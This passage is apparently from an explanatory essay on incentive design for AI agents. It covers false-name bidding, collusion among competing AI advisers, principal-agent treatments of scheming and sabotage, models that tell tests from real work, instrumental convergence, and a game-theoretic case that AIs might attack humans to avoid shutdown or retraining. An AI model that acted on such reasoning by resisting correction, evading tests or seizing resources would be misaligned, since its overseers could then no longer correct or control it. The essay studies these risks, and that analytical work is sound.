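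VCG itself is safe from false-name bidding in some markets. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that bidders never gain from using false names if the other bidders, taken together, value extra items less the more they already have. The rival in the attack breaks this condition, because a second item raises the value of its bundle from 0 to 10. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that combinatorial auctions are often held because some items are worth more together.

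False names can also backfire. Suppose the rival wants only one of the two items, no matter which, and values it at 4. An honest agent would win the pair and pay 4. Under two names, it would pay 4 for each item, or 8 for a pair worth 6. Gafni and colleagues used this risk to show that honest bidding can remain an equilibrium when bidders are unsure what their rivals want. With two bidders and two identical items, honest bidding is an equilibrium if each bidder has at least a two-thirds chance of wanting only one item, whatever the distribution of values. With three or more bidders, no such threshold works for every distribution.

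Software makes false names much easier to create. A program can start a hundred copies of itself in minutes, while a person who wants a hundred accounts needs a hundred email addresses and much more time. Websites often slow mass registration with CAPTCHAs, which are tests that people pass and computers fail. A market built for AI bidders can't use them because every legitimate bidder would fail too.

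Identity checks would have to be based on the principal rather than the program, so that two copies of one program working for different firms count as two bidders and two different programs working for one firm count as one. Registering each agent to a legally responsible owner, which Hadfield and Koh consider as a way to enforce contracts, would also help. Conitzer and Yokoo show that an auctioneer doesn't have to check everybody. In the attack above, the auctioneer would only need to require proof of identity for both winning names. The agent could provide it for only one, so the auctioneer would cancel the other bid. The remaining name would then either lose or pay 10 for a single item that the agent has no use for.

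False names do even more damage in votes, which designers of multi-agent systems sometimes use to combine agents' answers. Conitzer and Yokoo report that, when there are two options, the best rule that gives nobody a reason to vote twice is to accept a unanimous vote and otherwise toss a coin. Under this rule, if 100 agents prefer one option and one prefers the other, each option has an even chance of winning.

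### Colluding bidders and self-interested designers

Identity checks don't stop separate bidders from colluding. In another of Yokoo and colleagues' examples, two bidders each value their favourite item at 10, the other item at 9 and the pair at 18. If both bid honestly, each wins their favourite and pays 8. If each pretends to want only their favourite, they win the same items and pay nothing, so together they gain 16 at the seller's expense.

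This arrangement is more stable than an ordinary price-fixing agreement. The three firms in CORE Econ's market could each earn more by undercutting the others. With the bidders, each one's lie lowers only the other's price, so neither gains by breaking the deal.

The person who writes the rules may also be self-interested. The Academy expects institutions to reflect the interests of whoever designs them. Myerson and Satterthwaite analyse a profit-maximizing broker between a buyer and a seller. If valuations range from $0 to $1,000, such a broker would let Erika and Peter trade only if their valuations were at least $500 apart. That would eliminate half of the possible gains from trade, compared with 16% under the best mechanism. A company that runs a marketplace for AI agents could be in the broker's position.

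In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) consider what a platform could do if it wanted to maximize welfare, treating the choice of which agent to deploy as a game. In one example, two firms send AI agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second firm can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. Both firms choose the cheap model, and the second adds the tool because it then wins a larger share of the deal. Each firm ends up with 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first firm gets 4.62 and the second 3.85, so the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. But the second firm is slightly worse off and would have a reason to get around the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that bans can invite this.

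A platform can sometimes improve the result by promising a payment that it never has to make. Suppose two firms' agents can communicate in ordinary language or in a rigid format. If both use language, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use the format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, each gets −2. The platform promises the first firm a bonus of 6 if it uses language while the second firm uses the format. Language is now the first firm's best choice whatever the second firm does. The second firm can work this out, so it uses language too, and the platform pays nothing. This works only if both firms believe that the platform would pay. Open-source projects often have no central authority that could make such a promise.

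### Supervisors and hidden behaviour

A company may also have to design incentives within its own AI system. In many multi-agent systems, a supervising agent splits a job into parts, hands them to other agents and combines their results. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that designers should apply the economics of delegation to these systems. In a principal-agent problem, a principal delegates work to an agent that knows things the principal can't easily observe and may have different goals. The principal can be a person or, as here, another AI agent.

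A supervisor often can't see everything its sub-agents see. Each sub-agent works from its own limited window of text, and its report may leave out its reasoning or give reasoning that doesn't match how it reached its answer. Even a supervisor with full access would have to spend time reading it all, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating.

Economists divide the resulting problems into two kinds. Hidden information, or adverse selection, arises before the principal hands over the task, as when a used-car seller conceals a fault. Hidden action, or moral hazard, arises afterwards, as when an unsupervised employee slacks off. Rauba and colleagues apply this division to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with its principal's. A model that behaves well during testing to gain trust and access is hiding information about itself, while a deployed model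 that secretly sabotages its work is taking a hidden action.

The standard remedy for hidden action is to pay for results. Rauba and colleagues use the example of a gold miner whose employer can't see how hard he works. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from one-third to two-thirds. On a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard. With a $100 bonus for a good find, working hard raises his expected pay by about $33, so he will do it if the effort costs him less than that. The employer's expected profit then rises from $1,000 to about $1,433.

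They ask designers to look for similar remedies for AI systems. These could include contracts that lead agents to reveal their abilities, audits triggered by unusual behaviour, reputation scores, tournaments between agents and internal prediction markets. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test any of these proposals.

The biggest difficulty is knowing how to reward an AI agent. A fine on a firm will influence an agent that faithfully serves that firm, because the agent cares about the firm's money. But if an agent picked up an unknown goal in training, the designer doesn't know what would reward it. Rauba and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a "contract" with a language model would be. They also argue that economic models may fit these agents better than they fit people, because developers train the agents to optimize an objective. But an agent trained on an objective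 may not pursue it, and their own argument for worrying about scheming depends on that possibility. Only experiments can settle whether language models respond to bonuses and fines as the miner does.

Unlike employers, supervisors of AI agents can run the same agent thousands of times on tasks with known answers. This is a powerful way to find hidden faults unless the agent can tell a test from real work, and Rauba and colleagues cite evidence that some models try to tell the difference.

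### Moves outside the rules

All of these proofs assume that agents choose from moves the designer has listed. In a second-price auction, the list contains only bids, so it leaves out opening another account, calling a rival or refusing to pay.

Conitzer and Yokoo give an example in which a bidder gains by using two names and abandoning one. One bidder offers $100 for items A and B together, and another offers $40 for A. A third bidder values B at $20 and would lose if she bid honestly. Instead, she bids $100 on A under one name and $60 on B under another. Under VCG, the first name owes $40 and the second owes nothing. She abandons the first account without paying and keeps B for free.

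Once designers know about a move, they can add it to the list of possible moves and look for rules that still work. They may have to accept a less efficient auction, as they do when bidders can use false names. It is much harder to list everything a highly capable program might do, such as breaking into the auctioneer's server and changing the bids. An agent that can do this has no reason to submit the bid that the rules make optimal.

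## Whether competition between misaligned AI systems can serve the user

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that a person who consults several competing AI models, each built to serve its maker's interests, can do as well as she would with one perfectly aligned model. This holds if the models' biases differ in the right way and she knows how to use what they tell her. The idea is similar to competition between shops, which gets shoppers a fair price without requiring honest shopkeepers.

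A single biased adviser may not help a user at all, even one who knows exactly how it is biased. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study an AI that has the answers to some yes-or-no questions and whose objective is to get the user to say yes as often as possible. Suppose there is one question, and the answer is yes 30% of the time. On her own, the user says no and is right 70% of the time. The AI recommends yes whenever that is correct, and in three-sevenths of the cases when it isn't. Its "yes" is then right half the time, so the user has no reason to reject it. She says yes 60% of the time and is still right only 70% of the time. Yachbes and Tardos prove that she also gains nothing from a longer list of questions if the answers are independent of one another. If the answers are correlated, she can gain, but her score is never more than 1.5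 times what she would get alone.

### How the game works

Collina and colleagues add rival advisers. Their game has five steps:

1. Each provider, meaning a company that offers a model, commits to a conversation rule. This fixes how its model will respond at any point in any conversation, much as releasing a model with fixed weights does.
2. The user learns these rules and decides how to question the models.
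3. The user and the models each observe something about the case. A doctor might examine the patient, while the models know the research literature.
4. They talk, and the user then chooses an action.
5. Everyone receives a payoff that depends on the user's action and on the true state of the world.

Providers in this game don't care whether the user consults them. They care only about what she ends up doing.

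The paper's main example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's objective is both to help patients and to get the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and the right one is worth 10 points to the patient and the wrong one 4. The doctor's score is the patient's benefit, and each model's score is that benefit plus 8 points if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug.

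| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor | Model A | Model B | Average of the two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| A | B | 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| B | A | 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| B | B | 10 | 10 | 18 | 14 |

Both models are badly misaligned with the doctor, since each scores its own drug higher even for patients who need the other one. But every prescription earns exactly one model its bonus, so the biases cancel and the average of their scores is always the doctor's score plus 4.

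The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs comes close to the user's payoff. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be provider i's. The condition holds with error ε if there are weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

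|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In the doctor's case, the weights are one half each, c is −4 and ε is zero.

### Why the providers become honest

Suppose that half the patients need each drug and the doctor can't tell which. Model A recommends its own drug to everyone who needs it and to half of those who need B. With this advice, the doctor averages 8.5 points, model A 14.5 and model B 10.5. Model B can respond by recommending its own drug to everyone who needs it and to only 40% of those who need A. The doctor now averages 8.8 points by following model B's advice, and model B's average rises to 14.4. Model A then has a reason to offer slightly more accurate advice. The models keep undercutting each other's bias, as the three firms did with prices, until both give unbiased advice.

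The proof doesn't depend on this back-and-forth. If the doctor's average payoff in some equilibrium is D, the two models' payoffs average D + 4. If D were below 10, at least one model would be getting less than 14. That model could get 14 by switching to complete honesty, because the doctor would then follow its advice. So D can't be below 10 in any equilibrium. When the condition holds only approximately, the weighted average can be off by ε before the switch and by another ε after it, so the user may lose up to 2ε.

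Consulting several biased models is not enough if their makers ignore each other. In an example from Collina and colleagues, a judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants convictions and the defence lawyer wants acquittals, and their payoffs add up to exactly the judge's. If each plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict by default, and the defence lawyer reveals just enough to get all the innocent and half the guilty acquitted. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as if she convicted everybody. If the lawyers respond to each other, she averages 2. The theorem therefore holds only if providers watch how rival models affect users' decisions and adjust to it.

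AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, also sets AI systems against each other for a human's benefit. Two systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. Each system's only objective is to win, so one's gain is the other's loss, and the hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Collina and colleagues allow any number of systems, which may share some goals and which compete to influence the user's action. Their theorem requires at least one provider that would rather have the user know the truth than leave things as they are, and the convex-hull condition guarantees one. The theorem does not require refutation to be easy.

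### What the three main results assume

The paper's three main theorems make different assumptions about how the user behaves. All three require the convex-hull condition and apply to every equilibrium.

| What the user does | What else must be true | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every model and makes the best possible use of the answers | A perfectly aligned model could lead her to the best action, given everything she and the models know | Within 2ε of the payoff from always taking that action |
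| Reports her beliefs honestly, and usually picks the action that looks best but sometimes another | Her information is worth less once she has the models', and vice versa | Within 2ε of the same payoff, minus errors that shrink as conversations get longer and her choices more careful |
| Evaluates all the models, then uses only the best one | Nothing more | Within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her |

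The honest but imperfect user in the middle row sounds the most realistic, but her guarantee is the weakest in practice. Even for a choice between two actions, the formula requires about 120 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth (on a scale from 0 to 1) 95% of the time. This is a worst case, so real conversations may converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

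The result in the last row is the most useful because its setting resembles how a hospital might test several products and sign a contract with one, and because it needs no assumption about who knows what. It guarantees only as much as an aligned model could deliver, which may be less than the ideal if, for example, conversations are short.

### Testing the convex-hull condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of misaligned models can match a user better than any one model does. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. A prompt telling the model to answer as an everyday person with common sense represented the user, and 100 rewordings of that prompt represented imperfectly aligned AIs. In a second test, the user's preferences were people's average film ratings in the MovieLens dataset, and the AIs were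 100 versions of a prompt to rate films as an average viewer.

With all 100 AIs available, the best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single AI on ETHICS and 71% lower on MovieLens. These gains held on items not used to fit the weights, so they aren't just overfitting. Squaring makes the gains look larger, however. The theorems use unsquared error, and on that scale the reductions are about 31% and 46%. The weights matter, since a simple average did worse than the best single AI on MovieLens. Results were similar when the AIs had more distinct personas, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

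The third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to Pew opinion surveys from Americans and nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen respondents on each of four surveys, a weighted combination of the models consistently matched the person better than the best single model did, and adding models generally helped.

These tests are fairly weak support for the condition, which must hold for every action and state. They measure average error, which can be small even if the mix is badly wrong in a few important cases. Rewording a prompt also does little to reproduce the incentives of a company selling a product. The ETHICS test is especially artificial because the same language model plays the user and all 100 AIs. OpinionQA at least compares real people with different models, but answers to survey questions are poor evidence of what a provider wants its users to do.

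The researchers also simulated the game in which the user picks one model, using small payoff tables with up to six providers. Each provider started with the advice it would give as a monopolist. Those the user hadn't chosen then took turns making her better offers, as long as they also gained, until none could improve further. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. Going from one provider to two often brought a large improvement. If this holds in real markets, a user may not need dozens of competitors.

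### Users who want different things

The provider of a public model may want to inform some users and withhold information from others. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), Collina, Goel and colleagues compare providers that must use one policy for all users with providers that can tailor a policy to each user.

If each provider must use a single policy for all users, every user can end up with useless advice. The paper proves this with an example in which two drillers each want to know which of 20 sites has oil. Finding it is worth 10 points, drilling in the wrong place is worth 0 and staying at home is worth 1. Without advice, a random guess is worth half a point on average, so both stay at home. Two providers know where the oil is. The first gets 1 point if Driller 1 finds it and 3 points if Driller 2 stays at home. The second gets the same payoffs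 with the drillers swapped. If both providers say nothing, each gets 3. A provider that publishes the location sends both drillers to the oil and gets only 1. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, although each driller would gain 9 points from advice that either provider could give.

Personalized policies break this equilibrium. The first provider can tell Driller 1 where the oil is and tell Driller 2 nothing, which raises its payoff from 3 to 4. The second provider does the same for Driller 2, so both drillers find the oil and each provider gets 1 point. The providers are now in a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the users benefit. Collina and colleagues point to a similar result from 1988, in which firms that could charge each customer a different price competed their prices down to cost.

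They prove more generally that with personalized policies, every user does about as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what every relevant provider knows. This requires each provider's payoff to be a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and each user's payoff to be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. Personalized policies also keep new users from undermining the guarantee, which can happen under a single policy because a provider that was honest with its existing users may go silent to keep a newcomer uninformed.

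Personalization is only safe with competition. A monopolist that can send private messages can exploit each user's particular weaknesses, as the paper acknowledges.

A single public policy can also work, but the condition is stricter. Each provider's objective must be a weighted combination of the users' objectives, and some policy, such as revealing everything, must be best for all users at once. When both conditions were tested on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the fitting error was 30–40% larger for the stricter one. The guarantee also multiplies this error by a factor that is large when some group gets little weight in every provider's objective. With one provider, the factor ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, though it fell sharply with two or three. Even with a factor of 7, an error of 0.05 would allow a user to lose 0.7 on a scale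 from 0 to 1.

### Where the argument can fail

The convex-hull condition fails if all the models are biased in the same direction. Suppose there is only one drug, 70% of patients need it, and the rest would do better with bed rest. Both models' sponsors own shares in the manufacturer, so each model's score includes an extra 8 points whenever the doctor prescribes the drug. If neither model discloses which patients need it, the doctor gives everyone the drug and averages 8.2 points instead of 10. Neither model will disclose this, because it would lose 2 points for each patient who got bed rest instead, and adding ten more models with the same bias would not change the result.

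Collina and colleagues also show that the condition is likely to hold if every developer aims for what the user wants and misses at random. But with ten actions, ten states and an allowed error of 0.1, their formula gives about 415 models as enough to be 95% sure that it holds. Fewer might be enough, but the errors must also be independent and average out to zero. Companies that train on similar text with similar methods will probably make some of the same mistakes. There is a hint of this in the survey data, where the mixes of models consistently fitted very conservative Americans worse than other ideological groups. The paper assumes the condition and leaves open how to check whether a real market meets it.

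In the original example, the two drug models would have less to share if they colluded to mislead the doctor, because their combined payoff is always twice the doctor's plus 8. In the drilling example, however, the providers would gain by agreeing not to personalize, since they get 3 points each if both stay silent and 1 each if they compete. The theorems don't cover such agreements, and providers that release new models every few months could punish a rival that broke one.

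Collina and colleagues don't include collusion in their list of limitations, but in pricing experiments *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that some language models collude far more than others, and *Institutional AI* (2026) found no evidence that mixing models from different providers reliably prevents it. A user's own AI agent may not protect her either. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how platforms and sellers can end up jointly exploiting the weaknesses of AI shopping agents without communicating.

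The paper is more open about how much it requires of the user. The doctor must know how each model behaves, draw the right conclusions from what it tells her and choose accordingly. If she can't tell slanted advice from honest advice, model B gains nothing by being more honest. If her judgement is only slightly off, the harm is limited. For example, if she switches models only for an improvement of at least 1 point, she can lose up to about 1 point. But people often most want expert advice when they can't judge it, and a provider may then do better by training its model to sound convincing.

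The paper also concedes that providers may not find an equilibrium, since computing one is hard even in simpler games, and that its results depend on commitment. An AI that remembers past conversations and adapts may not stick to the behaviour the user evaluated. The same problem arises if a model can recognize a test and behave well only until the contract is signed.

Finally, the models in this game can only talk, and the user always takes the action, so a provider has to earn her trust to influence the outcome. Suppose the hospital lets model A write prescriptions itself. Model A can then give drug A to everyone and average 15 points, compared with 14 under honest competition, whatever model B tells the doctor. Collina and colleagues don't list this limitation, but it may be the most serious one for AI agents, which people increasingly use to act on their behalf. The doctor could still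 dismiss model A if she can see the results and model A can't stop her.

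## Why alignment researchers expect harm from self-interested optimisers

The doctor in the drug example always wrote the prescriptions herself, which limited what a biased model could do. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, worry more about systems that act on their own. Some expect harm because a system's goal will leave out things people value. Others point out that power is useful for almost any goal, or that competition can push even well-meaning owners into using AI badly. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

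### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a robot an incomplete goal. She cares about several things that draw on the same limited resources, but the goal includes only some of them. In the paper's example, the designers of a website that ranks posts care about ad revenue, engagement quality, variety and the community's well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they tell the system to maximize revenue and engagement quality. Overall value rises for a while and then drops below where it started. The same happens whichever two of the four the goal includes.

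An example with two goods shows why. Suppose the site produces *a* units of ad revenue and *w* units of well-being, and the designers value a unit of each equally. Space on the page and users' attention are limited, so a² + w² can be at most 100. The system's only goal is ad revenue.

| Ad revenue | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
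| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The site starts in the top row and moves down. At first, an extra unit of revenue reduces well-being by only about 0.3 units, so the system makes the designers better off. By the fifth row, it reduces well-being by about 3.4 units. The system continues until there is no well-being left to lose, because its goal doesn't include well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system optimising an incomplete goal converges, every good missing from that goal ends up at its minimum. If a missing good were still above its minimum, the system could score higher by reducing it slightly and putting the freed resources into a good that its goal includes.

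The size of the loss depends on how low the goods missing from the objective can fall. In the table, the designers lose 2.4 points compared with the start. The paper's second theorem gives two conditions under which losses are unlimited. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad overall, which is usually true when each extra unit of a good benefits people less than the last. Second, at least one missing good must be able to fall low enough. The system will then eventually push the person's welfare below any given level, whatever optimization method it uses.

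Economists would call the missing good an externality. A factory that pays for steel but not for the river it pollutes will pollute it to save a little money, and the ranking system treats well-being the same way. Pollution usually hurts outsiders, but here the harm falls on the person who wrote the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare this person to someone who signs an incomplete contract, which leaves things out by mistake or because writing everything down would cost too much.

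One objection is that people keep supervising a system after they set its goal. If the designers could check the site regularly, they would let the system raise revenue to about 7 and then change its goal or switch it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of updating can guarantee steady improvement if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how often people check, and doesn't stop them from changing its goal.

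They also consider a robot that leaves everything outside its goal exactly as it was. Any gain on the goal is then a real gain, but somebody still has to identify everything the robot should leave alone, which was the original difficulty. In the table's example, this rule would also block all progress, because the site can raise revenue only by reducing some well-being.

Regularly updating the objective works well for a website, which engineers can retune every week, but less well for a system that acts faster than anyone can check. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a fixed goal tends to lead to catastrophe once a system is capable enough, and that limiting its capability avoids this.

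The theorem also assumes that one robot controls everything. In a market, someone else may own the missing good and charge for it. If the community had its own agent and could refuse changes to the site, that agent would demand more and more for each further unit of well-being the community gave up. The theorem is therefore most worrying for goods that nobody owns or that their owners can't protect.

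A goal can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards the real aim as if it were an aim in itself, an error studied in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). Suppose an agent that raises money for clinics scores 100 points for opening one and, by mistake, 5 points for each day its bank account is full. Opening a clinic empties the account, which takes 50 days to refill. An agent that keeps opening clinics averages about 2 points a day, while one that hoards the money gets 5, so the best-scoring agent never opens a clinic. The paper proves that a small error of this kind can be disastrous in one constructed example, but it does not show how often trained systems have such goals.

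### Why almost any goal favours power

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable enough system would seek resources such as money whatever its goal, even if the goal wasn't faulty. His example was a chess-playing robot. It would play better with more computing power, and it would play less chess if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal. Unless its designers took special care, it would therefore have reason to acquire computers and to resist both kinds of interference.

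In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would still pursue many of the same intermediate goals, including survival, better technology and more resources. He called this instrumental convergence.

Modest goals don't fully solve the problem. A purchasing program whose objective is to have 500 chairs gains nothing from another one, but it can never be completely certain that it has 500 or that nobody will take them. A second count, a better lock and a guard would each make success slightly more likely. If the objective includes nothing else, the program would spend any amount of other people's money on even a tiny improvement in its chance of success.

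The argument describes what a system with a lasting goal has reason to do. It doesn't apply to a system that cares only about its current answer, or to one that strongly dislikes taking what isn't its own. Whether training produces systems the argument applies to is an empirical question. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. These tests show that current models can behave this way, but researchers designed the situations to bring out that behaviour.

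### When trade pays better than taking

Firms seek resources too, and they mostly get them through trade. A self-interested agent will buy what somebody else owns instead of taking it only if buying works out better for the agent.

Markets rely on law to make buying a better choice than stealing. The first welfare theorem assumes this, since Ann and Ben swap apples for loaves only because neither can take everything. Omohundro made the related point that legal systems channel people's drive to acquire things into activities that benefit both sides. But courts and police can do this only if they are stronger than the agents they constrain.

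Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, use a simple example to show how the damage from war gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. Suppose humans and AIs could go to war over all the world's resources. War would destroy 20% of the resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could then expect 40% from war on average, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

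By the same calculation, the peace terms get worse for humans as AI gets stronger. If the AIs had a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 76% of the world's resources from a war and humans only 4%. Both sides would still prefer peace, but humans might have to accept little more than 4%. If the AIs could also win without destroying anything, no split would leave both sides better off than fighting.

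### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people don't need robots to share their values as long as both live under the same law. Workers could probably overpower retired people and take their savings, but they don't, because theft would threaten the property rights that workers also rely on. Robots that used law to keep the peace among themselves would have a similar reason to leave human property alone.

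This reply works only if the robots keep using a legal system that includes humans and excluding humans is costly. The historical evidence on the second point is mixed. Salib and Goldstein quote an account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants, since they couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. The seizures did harm trade more widely, as Hanson's argument predicts, but the Inquisition carried on.

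### Many limited services

Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI would take the form of power-seeking agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that it could consist of many services, each with a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a machine part within a fixed time and budget. Such a service has little to gain from seizing a data centre, because nothing that happens after the job is finished affects how well it did.

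Drexler's reply works only if customers are satisfied with limited services and nobody connects those services into an agent with open-ended goals. Salib and Goldstein assume instead that leading AI companies are trying to build systems that carry out long plans on their own. If customers will pay more for an agent that runs their whole business than for one that drafts their letters, companies have a strong reason to abandon Drexler's design.

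### Property and contract rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein assume that such agents will arrive and that their goals will differ from ours. Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals match the company's only partly, the company has good reason to replace or retrain it. A system that expects this has good reason to strike first. They model the situation as a game between AIs and humans, in which a human "attack" includes shutting a system down or changing its goals:

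| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack although both would prefer peace. Threatening the AIs with legal penalties doesn't help, because they already expect the worst. The two sides can't sign a peace treaty either, since the winner of a war would control the courts.

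Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose humans may exploit the AIs but not delete them, so that obedient AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AIs would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather exploit them than leave them alone for 3,000. Now suppose an attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To keep the AIs obedient, humans must give them more than 1,000, which leaves humans with less than 2,999. Humans would do better to leave the AIs alone, but then the AIs would attack.

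Salib and Goldstein's solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. In their model, each trade is worth 3 points to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than the 5,000 points it could have gained from a surprise attack, so both do better by staying at peace.

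In the model, neither side values future trades less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that adding such discounting would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but that is true only for very patient players. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d) points, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an AI that saw more than about a 20% chance each year of losing its rights would do better by attacking, even if humans were peaceful until then. Larger or more frequent trades would relax this limit, and Salib and Goldstein stress that their numbers are only illustrative. But whatever the numbers, AIs have a reason to attack if the government might soon repeal their rights.

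Even with patient players, mutual attack remains a second equilibrium. If either side expects an attack, its best choice is to attack first. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting the rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

Their argument also requires people to have something to sell. They expect human work to keep some value even if AIs become better at everything. Suppose an AI could earn $1,000 an hour from research, and repairing its servers would take it an hour but would take a person ten. The AI still gains by paying her anything under $1,000 for the job, because it would lose $1,000 of research income by doing the repair itself.

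This is the principle of comparative advantage. It shows that trade can be better for both sides than leaving each other alone, but not that trade is better than taking the other side's resources. If the AI could make $2,000 from the land and energy that keep her alive for those ten hours, it would gain more by seizing them than by hiring her. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace could fail if AIs run short of something humans need to survive.

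They also accept that an AI could use its rights to become rich and powerful enough to win a war while losing almost nothing. In their model, humans would otherwise have faced a war immediately, so at worst the rights delay it. But humans might have won the early war and would have no hope of winning the later one, in which case the rights would have made things worse.

Some evidence from human history suggests that trade can reduce conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Both studies are weak evidence about a much stronger AI, because they concern people, who can't copy themselves or work without sleep.

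The model also treats all AIs as one player. With many AIs, those that profit from trading with humans would have a reason to stop others from attacking. They could also join an attack and share what they took.

### Competition that removes restraint

In the next group of arguments, harm can occur even if nobody wants it. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they value. The rest then copy them or fail, so the advantage disappears and everyone has lost what they sacrificed.

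AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* uses pesticides as an example. A farmer who switches to a safer but more expensive product may lose customers to one who doesn't, and then nobody is better off. AI could find more effective pesticides, but competition would also favour ones whose harm is harder to trace to the farmer who used them.

Alexander's traps are rarely complete. He lists several things that hold them back, including spare resources, physical limits, and the need to keep customers and workers happy. For example, even a ruthless employer has to let people sleep. Alexander fears that technology will weaken these limits, as it could by replacing those people with AI workers that never sleep.

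AI Impacts gives another example. Shoppers who don't compare prices carefully leave firms some room to treat their workers well. If shopping agents compare every price, a firm that spends slightly more on its staff may not survive. Hadfield and Koh count easier comparison shopping as a likely benefit of AI agents. It may well benefit buyers, but workers could end up worse off.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that making them only 95% selfish would change the outcome. That much concern for others may be enough when the temptation is small. In the lake with ten fishers, a fisher who takes an extra tonne ends up 0.8 tonnes ahead, while the other nine lose 1.8 tonnes in total. The fisher would hold back only if they cared roughly 44% as much about the others' losses as about their own gain. A little kindness may do more good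 by making people willing to report cheats or pay for a warden.

Dan Hendrycks makes an evolutionary version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems vary, developers copy the ones that do well, and the less successful ones disappear. He argues that over many rounds this will favour systems that are good at spreading, even if they spread by deceiving people or gaining power.

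But selection favours whatever the selectors reward. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, and most dogs are friendly to their owners. Buyers will select against deceptive AIs if they can recognize them, but otherwise they will select for systems that deceive them well. The strength of Hendrycks's argument therefore depends largely on how well tests can detect deception.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes ways AI could lead to human extinction without any single person or machine causing it. In one story, companies use AI to replace first their workers and then their managers. The automated companies trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that no longer needs anyone outside it. People eventually realize that the web isn't serving them, but by then they depend on it too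 heavily to shut it down, and it uses up the resources they need to live.

One objection is that a company loyal to its shareholders could automate just as fully, join the same web, produce just as cheaply and pay its profits to people. Critch's story therefore holds only if something would make loyal companies lose.

### Gradual disempowerment step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most detailed account of how competition could take control away from people. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. The process would go roughly as follows:

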